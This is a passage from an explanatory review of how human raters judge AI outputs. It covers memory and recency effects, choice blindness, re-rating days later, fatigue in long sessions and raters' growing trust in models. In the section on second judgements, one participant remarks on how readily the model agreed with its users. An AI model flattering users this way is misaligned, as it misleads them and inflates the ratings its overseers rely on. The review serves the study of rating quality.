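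Other explanations fit as well. The opening turns were mostly greetings, so workers could learn little from them about a bot's quality. When workers compared two bots' replies side by side, the strongest bot won only about half the time in the first turn or two and did better later. A worker who gave the later turns more weight may simply have been relying on more informative evidence. By the fifth or sixth turn, the worker had also formed an opinion of the bot, which could have influenced both the mark for that turn and the final rating.

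The same study compared ways of collecting judgements. The table shows how often workers preferred the strongest bot to each of three rivals.

| Rival | Choosing between replies at each turn (%) | Choosing between two whole conversations (%) | Rating each bot from 1 to 5 at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot with no minimum reply length | 74 | 77 | 58 |
| Much smaller bot | 49 | 56 | 60 |
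| Same size, not trained on dialogue | 93 | 70 | 71 |

In the first column, a bot wins a conversation if workers chose its replies in most of turns two to six. This magnifies a consistent lead, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the turn-by-turn method was by far the best at exposing the bot that had no dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suspect that its nonsensical replies were more obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation than to someone who read the whole exchange later. No method was best for all three rivals. The final 1-to-5 ratings also varied more between batches of data than the other measures did. These bots were far weaker than current models, so the win rates are of historical interest, but raters still have to choose between judging turns and judging whole conversations.

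*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) also found that the last turn had more influence. Crowd workers read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They rated three of the recommender's replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page, without being able to go back. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than anything in the preceding turns. But the aim of these conversations was to find a film the other person wanted to watch, so it is sensible for a rater to give extra weight to the moment when that happens or fails to happen.

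#### Newer multi-turn studies

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations between crowd workers and an assistant, averaging 8.7 turns each. The workers rated their own conversations, but nobody scored the individual turns. The researchers converted each turn into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measured the distances between points.

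Satisfaction was highest when the first reply was far in meaning from the request and a steady conversation followed, and lowest when the first reply was close but the conversation then jumped about. This resembles the worked example, where the conversation with a bad first turn scored higher. However, distance in meaning is only a rough measure of quality, and users may have good reason to value an assistant that recovers from a mistake. In casual conversations, satisfaction depended on the single reply that came closest to what the user said, rather than on average closeness. Gooding and Grefenstette describe this as "peak moments" of connection, though they did not test the peak-end rule.

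*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI judge scores conversations, cites their work for the opposite emphasis, that early turns affect perceived quality most. It therefore includes a score meant to account for this. In a ten-turn conversation, the first two turns get a weight of 0.10 each and the other eight share the remaining 0.80, which is also 0.10 each, so the weighted score equals the plain average. If a conversation stops after five turns, the formula gives the first two turns 0.10 each and the last three about 0.27 each, which favours late turns. Designers of such scores have little firm evidence for favouring either early or late turns.

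A rater's overall preference can depend on which turns they weight most heavily. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people's ratings of human-written replies rose slightly over the conversation, while ratings of a language model's replies fell. Averaged over all turns, the two did not differ significantly in overall quality. A rater who gave most weight to the last few turns would have preferred the human writer, whereas focusing on the opening would have improved the model's rating relative to the human's.

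Collecting a rating for each turn before asking about the whole conversation can reduce the load on memory. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this for *InterMT*, a dataset of 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Models that learned from the turn-level preferences captured people's judgements better than models that learned directly from preferences between whole conversations. Distorted memory could contribute to this difference, but a long conversation is also harder for a model to evaluate, and the study does not separate the two causes.

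Rating each turn could change the final rating by making every moment more memorable. However, *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that viewers of film clips gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated the clips moment by moment, which is some evidence against this effect.

### Memory for one's own choices

Raters can also forget what they chose. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and most people then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

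Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better AI response in 20 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Each pair disappeared after the choice. On half of the trials, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response the person had rejected. Participants did not report anything wrong in 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four.

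One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one that mentioned Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons suggest that people remembered more than the figure of 91% implies.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps (%) |
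|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9.0 |
| Gave a reason that fitted their original choice | 34.5 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped response | 21.0 |
| Gave a reason too vague to fit either | 35.5 |

In about a third of the swaps, people apparently remembered what they had liked but did not object to the text on the screen. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine participants who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Only about a fifth of the reasons people gave show that they had adopted the wrong response as their own.

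The experiment shows that memory for a choice can be weak within seconds, at least when the rejected text is no longer visible and the rater had no strong stake in the decision. The reasons raters write after choosing may therefore not accurately explain their choices. This matters to developers who collect written justifications with their labels, especially if their interface hides the rejected answer. Wu points out that professional platforms often keep both answers on screen.

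It does not show that raters' preferences drift. Participants made each choice before the swap, with both responses in front of them, and in ordinary labelling that first click is what the platform stores. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the results cannot show whether a rater would choose differently an hour or a month later. Wu says that the design does not address change over time, and lists repeated testing as future work. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, which is a separate experiment about the effects of wrong labels.)

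Ratings from memory are also much noisier than ratings of something in view. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs, each shown with a name such as "Brooke" or "Paul". The participants later rated the photographs again, both by looking at them and from the names alone. The researchers kept only the cases where a participant could match the name to the right photograph. Even then, differences from the original ratings had almost seven times as much variance when participants rated from memory as when they could see the photograph. A name is a weak reminder of a picture, and some correct matches were guesses, so the gap would probably be smaller for a rater thinking back to a familiar model.

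In the same work, however, memory of earlier ratings affected the variance of the repeated ratings by only about 10% when people rated nine or more pictures. If that holds for text, researchers who repeat an item among dozens of others can expect raters to mostly judge it afresh.

### Judging the same answer two days later

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect second judgements. It first asked people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini straight away. If the user later opened an email that seemed related to the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, the extension showed the original prompt and answer again and asked for a new rating. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

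| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | .083 |

When users changed their trust rating, they lowered it four times out of five. Their ratings of the other qualities also became less favourable, which for harmfulness meant a higher rating. But the evidence is weak. With five comparisons, one p-value of .045 could easily arise by chance, and the 71 ratings came from eight people, so they are not independent. The five-point scale could also explain part of the pattern. If most first ratings were 4s and 5s, later ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

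Users saw the answer again before they re-rated it, so forgetting probably didn't cause the changes. In interviews, they described learning something new. One had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, then learned it had been repealed. Another found a recipe less clear and the meal less good than the answer had led them to expect, though that recipe was not among the rated conversations. The study itself may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had drawn attention to how readily the model agreed with its users.

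BITE reveals a different problem from recency or peak effects. A rater who scores an answer immediately may report their impression accurately but still score it too high, because the answer's faults only appear when someone uses it. Raters need more information to avoid this error, not better memory or shorter sessions. WebGPT's contractors got that information by checking references.

### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

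Raters plausibly remember a model's impressive outputs and forget its failures. A clever proof or a funny poem is more worth telling a colleague about than a slightly wrong date. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Hastie and Park describe experiments by Tversky and Kahneman in which the more easily people could remember words, the more common in English they judged them to be.

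The size of the distortion depends on how unequally the rater recalls excellent outputs and failures. Suppose a rater sees 200 outputs from a model, of which 20 are excellent, 20 are failures and the rest are ordinary. If the rater later recalls half of the excellent outputs and a fifth of the failures, they remember 10 excellent outputs and 4 failures. Failures then seem to make up 29% of the excellent and failed outputs, when they actually make up 50%. If the recall rates are swapped, failures seem to make up 71%, and the rater underrates the model.

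There are good reasons to expect the second pattern. In a much-cited 2001 review, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Roy Baumeister and colleagues concluded that bad events generally affect people more than good ones and that people process bad information more thoroughly. Li, Yi and colleagues also observe that unpleasant experiences tend to have a more sharply defined peak, and that peak effects are less consistent for pleasant ones. One study of meals found hardly any peak effect. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. Participants made that choice soon after seeing the errors, so the experiments measured how much weight they gave the errors, not how long they remembered them.

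Raters may seem to have forgotten failures that they never noticed. Crowd workers, for example, missed most of the errors in emissions figures that they could catch only by knowing the accounting rules. A rater who overlooks a subtle mistake will still think well of the model afterwards. This could explain why obvious errors damage a model's reputation but fluent ones do not.

No study of preference raters appears to have tested whether they remember successes better than failures. A direct test would need raters to judge a long series of outputs visibly labelled "Model X" or "Model Y". Independent experts would first rate the quality of each output, and the researchers would then place a few excellent outputs and a few failures, equally far from the average, at random positions in the series. Raters would score each output as they saw it, so the researchers could tell which failures they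 had noticed. Only some raters would be told at the start that they would also have to rate the models overall. Half of each group would give these overall ratings at the end of the session and half a week later. All raters would then try to pick out the outputs they had seen from a mixture of old and new ones.

The analysis could use an equation such as

overall rating = b₀ + b₁ × average + b₂ × (best − average) − b₃ × (average − worst) + b₄ × (last − average)

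If raters average what they see, b₂, b₃ and b₄ will be zero. If they remember successes and forget failures, b₂ will be larger than b₃, and they will recognise excellent outputs more reliably than failures they had noticed at the time. Both differences will then be greatest among raters who did not expect the question. A large b₃ would mean that failures dominate, and a large b₄ would indicate a recency effect.

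Even strong selective recall could have little effect on most blind preference labels, because raters can seldom tell whether an anonymous answer came from the same model as a brilliant reply from the day before. It would matter much more in an end-of-project survey or a star rating for a chat product.

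## Fatigue over long sessions

Tired raters may judge an output badly even if they remember earlier outputs perfectly. Labels contain no direct record of tiredness, so researchers usually infer it when the quality of a person's work falls the longer they work and recovers after rest. A tired rater may make more random errors, answer faster, or repeat the same answer without considering each item. They may also rely on easily noticed cues, such as which output is longer.

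One way to describe the random errors is with a lapse rate, λ, the share of items on which the rater guesses:

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − λ) × σ(q_A − q_B) + λ / 2

With a λ of 0.2, the chance of picking the better answer falls from 73% to 68% when it is better by 1, and from 95% to 86% when it is better by 3. Lapses therefore reduce accuracy more on easy pairs, where an attentive rater is nearly always right, which is why trivial test questions can detect them.

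Relying on length, by contrast, pushes many labels in the same direction, like the growing weight on style described earlier.

### Boredom, minimum effort and practice

A bored rater may not be tired, and a change of task might help more than a rest. In practice, boredom and fatigue are hard to separate. Some research suggests that how fatigued workers become depends more on their motivation than on the total time they work.

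Satisficing is deliberately doing the least work that the client will accept, and a rater can do it from the first item. Raters may also answer without a real opinion, which looks similar in the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in one direction, so it would not average out. But that result does not depend on how long the annotators had been working.

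Practice has the opposite effect to fatigue. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite several crowdsourcing studies in which workers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. The time per item dropped quickly, then levelled off. In their own study of students labelling tweets, they compared an early phase with a later one and discarded any labels made after that, to keep fatigue out of the comparison.

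Much of the benefit may come from training raters before they start. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 experienced English teachers scored recorded answers from a speaking test before training and in three sessions of 100 answers afterwards. Training brought their scores closer to each other's and to the reference scores, but further scoring experience appeared to add little.

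The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Quality of labels | Speed | Effect of a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls during the session | Faster if the rater skims, slower if they struggle | Quality recovers |
| Boredom | Falls when the work is monotonous | Often faster | Small unless the task changes |
| Minimum effort | Low from the start, or once the rater knows what will pass | Fast | None |
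| Practice | Rises early, then levels off | Faster, then steady | Most of the gain remains |

Faster answers are consistent with every row of the table, so speed alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Practice can also hide fatigue. If a rater's accuracy rises by 3 points in the first hour as they learn the job and then falls by 3 points as they tire, it will be the same at the start and end of the session.

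### An experiment on working hours

The most direct test of how working hours affect raters comes from exam scoring. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four schedules with different shift and session lengths. The 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks from the TOEFL iBT, an English test for university applicants. Of these, 5,446 already had an agreed "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement between raters.

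Raters on shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate and more consistent on average. They were also more productive, so working slowly does not explain their accuracy. Raters who worked a six-hour shift in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent. Overall accuracy was high, so the longer schedules seem to have made scoring only somewhat worse.

This is strong evidence that working hours matter for trained raters doing demanding work, but fatigue may appear differently in text comparisons. A tired rater can skim two written answers and click after ten seconds, but has to listen to a spoken answer at the speed of the recording.

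### Crowd workers over months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected to find fatigue among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but found almost none. Their data covered three tasks about images: describing them, writing questions and answers about them, and checking whether other workers' questions and answers were correct. The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took about five to seven hours. The busiest 1% of the workers who described images each worked roughly 45 eight-hour days.

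| Task | Accuracy at the start (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) | Average change per worker, up or down (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9 | 96.6 | 3.3 |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4 | 87.5 | 3.1 |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1 | 89.0 | 3.1 |

Workers who checked answers also got faster, apparently through practice, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4 with no loss of accuracy. A worker's accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average.

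About 7% of workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions settled into minimum effort, eventually submitting much the same sentences for almost any picture. Their work still counted as correct because the sentences were true. A preference rater who always chose the longer answer could also pass an agreement check, because the majority often prefers it.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were only as careful as they had to be. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict rule, which required 96% accuracy on test questions, or a lenient one, which required 70%. Under each rule, some workers could see their score and the threshold, and others could not. Accuracy averaged between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers were no less careful under the lenient rule. But the groups differed in who kept working. Of the 267 workers who could see that they had to reach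 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

This self-selection helps explain why the results differ from those of the experiment on speaking tests. Crowd workers can leave or take a break as soon as they feel tired, so the labels come mostly from people who feel able to continue. Raters on a fixed shift are expected to keep going. Spending four seconds checking a fact about a picture is also much easier than scoring a spoken answer.

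The two studies also cover different timescales. Hata and colleagues tracked accuracy across each worker's whole time on the task, which could last months. A worker who was 92% accurate in the first hour of every day and 84% accurate in the fourth would have the same daily average in the first week and the last. The study is therefore good evidence that quality does not decline over weeks, but it provides little evidence about changes within a day.

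### Experts who choose their own breaks

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 specialists in England as they read mammograms from about 1.07 million women. They counted how many cases each specialist had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The proportion of cancers the specialists found did not change over the course of 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours to read.

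The specialists called back fewer women for further tests as a session went on. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, which meant fewer false alarms, since most women who are called back do not have cancer. The average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. The drop in recalls was not simply due to later cases being easier, because in one part of the trial two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

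The specialists probably came to require more evidence before recalling someone, rather than becoming better at spotting cancer. This is closer to a shift in their standard than a loss of skill. Rest partly reversed the change. The recall rate started at about 5% after a night away and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. People who flag harmful AI outputs might similarly let more borderline cases through after two hours, even if they can still tell good outputs from bad ones.

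A higher threshold for flagging a case can also do harm. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, radiologists gave 19% fewer false alarms over the first 100 cases of a session but also found 5% fewer cancers.

Tests outside the clinic can give quite different results. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning and 72% in the late morning, whereas in the English clinics this share rose during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that people in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm a patient. In the classic laboratory studies of attention, a signal also appears only briefly, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist has finished with it, as do two chatbot answers that a rater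 is comparing.

However, fatigue can affect clinical work. Mou and colleagues also describe a study that compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior colleagues approved. The drafts generally became less similar to the approved versions as the day went on, with some recovery around lunchtime. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, but writing a report takes more sustained work than deciding whether to recall someone.

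### Signs of fatigue in annotation data

Long runs of the same answer are often taken as a sign that a rater has stopped thinking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found such runs when three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Between the first batch and the seventh, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance. With five labels to choose from, any two students therefore agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest for two of the students.

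Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of working on autopilot, but a change in how often a student uses each label could also produce them. If labels come in random order, the expected length of a run is

average run = 1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so careful work would produce an average run of 1.6. A student who came to use 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral would average 1.8 while still reading every tweet. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", so a shift in where the students drew that line is plausible.

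The students' labelling speed is not clear evidence of fatigue either. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting much faster.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The gap averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, as the students fitted the work around deadlines and tests. They may have been more careful or discussed the tweets when they worked at the same time, and their standards may have drifted apart later. Fatigue may also have played a part, but the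 study does not separate it from these explanations.

#### Large declines are rare in short sessions

Mou and colleagues looked for declining accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and ships. They compared each worker's first 100 answers with the last 100 and found 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

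From these 18, the researchers chose three workers as models for simulated experts whose accuracy changes. One was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then declined sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. These cases show that a decline isn't always gradual, but they can't be used to estimate how common drift is, because the researchers picked them for drifting. A better guide is the full count of 18 in 2,571, or 0.7%. Smaller declines could be more common, and 200 easy pictures are a light load compared with a day of reading.

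#### Repeat items

Repeating items is a more direct check, because the rater judges the same thing twice. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied how often the phrase "rather than" appears in research papers and whether it annoys readers. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 examples without knowing which papers they came from. In each of two batches, 40 examples from early in a person's sequence reappeared later without warning.

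Each annotator labelled about 80 examples a second time. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, and few examples moved into or out of the "annoying" category. This suggests that neither became much more or less easily annoyed within a batch, though the study could have missed a modest change with so few repeats. The first annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. This annotator found 11.5% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the main set, compared with 17.9% in a separate set labelled later. The two sets contained different examples, so the comparison is inexact, but it is consistent with the annotator becoming harsher rather than too tired to read the examples.

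### Decision fatigue

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. If it is a general feature of decision-making, it should affect preference raters as well as judges and doctors.

The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where they are. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites the finding alongside studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics or opioids later in the day.

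This interpretation requires the cases to come in roughly random order, which Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner's later simulations showed that sensible planning could produce part of the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will refuse parole more often then. Tiredness may still have played a part, but the original figures probably exaggerate its effect.

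Some of the better evidence for decision fatigue comes from finance, where forecasts of a company's earnings can later be checked against the actual figures. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* summarises an analysis of 605,835 such forecasts. Analysts were less accurate and relied more on shortcuts when they had already issued many forecasts that day. But analysts can choose the order of their work, so they may leave the companies they know or care about least until last.

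#### A large test with nurses

Nurses on telephone helplines have less control over the order of their cases. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) tested whether nurses in Scotland made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break, using about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the same idea on a similar Swedish service, using 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They fixed their predictions and methods before they had access to the data, so they could not choose whichever analysis showed an effect.

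Their main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, more or less at random. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break.

Researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common urgency rating for a given type of problem, and would give higher ratings to be safe.

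| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Average urgency (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| End of one shift against start of another | 7% higher (95% interval: 6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.05 higher (0.00 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.04 lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

All four differences were small, and the two around breaks went in the opposite direction to the one fatigue would predict. By the researchers' calculation, each result was at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. The comparison between shifts used about 9,600 calls and the one around breaks about 3,800, so there is less evidence than the headline total suggests, but still enough to make a large effect unlikely.

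A simpler analysis of the same service would have suggested the opposite. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues warn against attributing this rise to fatigue, because the mix of patients changes during the day and local clinics close. Preference data can mislead in the same way if a developer sends out harder prompts or a new model's outputs in the afternoon.

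Nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were right, so the study does not show that tired nurses were as accurate as fresh ones. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call, which may have kept their decisions consistent. Most preference raters have only a set of guidelines.

### Comparing two long answers

There is hardly any direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that label quality fell by 0.08 an hour among people who chose the better of two answers, by 0.06 among people who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among people who used a proposed method that also records hesitation. Each group had only five people, so one or two who tired easily could account for the differences. The size of the decline is also hard to believe. If quality runs from 0 to 1, people choosing between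 two answers would lose 0.32 in four hours, far more than the larger studies of other tasks would suggest.

Small declines in accuracy are hard to detect in preference data because so many labels are already doubtful. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%, and that there is usually no correct answer to check against. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong early in a session and 23% are wrong late in it. A developer would need about 3,000 labels from each part of the session, all for pairs with a known right answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

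Some raters may also be worn out before a session's recorded start. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters may move between preference labelling and reviewing harmful content for the same employer. This is a hypothesis, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

Fatigue in this work most likely takes the form of incomplete reading. Two 400-word answers take about 200 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after 40 seconds has had time to read about a fifth of the text. They can still see which answer is longer, which has more headings and how each one begins, but they will probably miss a false claim in the sixth paragraph. Time per word is therefore a better warning sign than time per item, though a low time per word can also mean that an experienced rater quickly spotted a decisive flaw.

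The helpline nurses are probably the closest match for raters making slow comparisons such as WebGPT's, because they also handled a few demanding cases an hour. Their decisions hardly changed over a shift. The speaking-test experiment is more concerning because it measured accuracy and found that longer hours reduced it. Together, the two studies suggest that several hours of comparisons will usually make labels somewhat worse, but not useless. The risk is probably greatest for contractors who compare long answers on fixed shifts, or who are paid per task and need the money. It should be smallest for volunteers on sites such as Chatbot Arena, who can stop whenever they like.

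## Whether raters come to trust a model

A well-rested rater may also stop checking outputs carefully because the earlier ones seemed good. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting what a model says, while trust is an attitude that can lead to it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people can rely on a model without trusting it, since they also accept its answers to save time or effort. A rater with a quota to meet might distrust a model and still approve its answer after a glance.

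The worry is that raters gradually come to trust a model they judge every day, and so approve too much of what it writes. For this to happen, five things must be true:

1. The rater can tell that the outputs come from the same model.
2. Most of the early outputs look good.
3. The rater fails to notice many of the errors.
4. Trust then takes the place of checking.
5. Checking less changes the label.

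How many of these hold depends largely on how the developer collects the labels.

### Which labels trust can change

Suppose a rater gives a bonus, T, to any output from a model they trust. If both outputs in a pair come from that model, the bonus cancels out, just as severity does. If the rater trusts only the model that wrote A, and recognises it by its name or style, the bonus remains, and a T of 0.4 would make them choose A 60% of the time when the two outputs are equally good. In an absolute rating, a T of 0.4 has the same effect as a 0.4 fall in severity.

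Trust can do harm even when the bonus cancels, because a rater who checks less will miss more errors. Suppose A reads 0.5 better than B but contains a false claim that should count 2 against it. A rater who checks the claim sees A as 1.5 worse and picks it 18% of the time. A rater who doesn't check sees A as 0.5 better and picks it 62% of the time. If raters check 80% of such claims, they pick A 27% of the time, and if they check only 40%, they pick it 45% of the time.

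| Kind of rating | Can the rater recognise the model? | What growing trust would do |
|---|---|---|
| Blind pair from one model | Perhaps, by its style | Favours neither side, but helps fluent errors if raters check less |
| Blind pair from two models | Only by style | Favours a familiar style if the rater trusts it |
| Scores for one model throughout a project | Usually | Raises the scores |
| Thumbs up or down in a chat product | Yes | Raises approval |

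Missed errors can also increase trust. If a model is wrong in 20% of its outputs and the rater notices half of these errors, the model appears to be wrong 10% of the time. If the rater relaxes and notices only a quarter, it appears to be wrong 5% of the time, which seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary.

### Reliance with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn whether to rely on an assistant. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could change their answer after each conversation.

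The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest. After each conversation, the screen showed the students the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, which was the main test, the assistant always disagreed with the student's answer, whatever its record, and was right for about half of the students.

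A second experiment with 128 students was identical except that the students got no feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it differed from their own.

| Assistant's record | First conversation, with feedback (%) | Fourth, with feedback (%) | Fifth, with feedback (%) | Fifth, without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
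| Right half the time | 77 | 54 | 80 | 88 |
| Always wrong | 56 | 35 | 61 | 89 |

With feedback, students learned to tell the assistants apart, though imperfectly. Even after four errors in a row, the always-wrong assistant changed 61% of students' answers in the fifth conversation. That conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, which probably explains why the figure is higher than in the fourth. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference, and its success in changing answers did not vary systematically over the first four conversations.

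Each percentage in the first two columns comes from only roughly 20 students, because the assistant disagreed in only half of the early conversations. The gap in the first conversation cannot be due to trust, because the assistant had no track record yet. False answers were harder to defend. Across both experiments, the assistant won 84% of first disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

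Jones and colleagues ran the two experiments at different times, so the students in them might have differed. In a third experiment, they therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. They also used a harder final test, in which the assistant argued against the correct answer the student had been surest of. Among students who got feedback, 67% of answers changed when the assistant had always been right before, and 21% changed when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

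Some of these students saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer. This message persuaded far fewer of them, but when they received feedback, they too relied more on an assistant that had been right (25% against 6%). Students may therefore have learned how useful the assistant's answers were as clues, without forming any relationship with it.

#### A high start instead of a gradual rise

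The argument about raters assumes that trust builds over time. Jones and colleagues expected something similar, but concluded that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained". Their fourth experiment tested this with 263 people recruited online, who got feedback and talked to either GPT-5 or another person. GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, a rise that could be due to chance. For a human adviser with the same perfect record, the share of disagreements won went from 50% to 51%.

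A small rise is still possible. The first-conversation figure for GPT-5 is inflated because the model was right in most of those disagreements but only half of the final ones. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was equally likely to be right, its success rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant. Another reasonable comparison left the result just short of significance. A success rate that starts at around 80% also has little room to rise.

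High initial trust would affect ratings differently from growing trust. If raters are too accepting from their first hour, their labels will be too favourable throughout, and comparing early labels with late ones won't reveal the problem. If they later discover errors, they will become harsher, whereas growing trust would make them more lenient.

Most preference labelling resembles the experiments without feedback, since there is usually no answer key. Raters can still notice some errors themselves, but this may not make them trust the model less. In the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the assistant's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them early on. Yet those who had seen only false answers were no less likely to accept the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim but not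 to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

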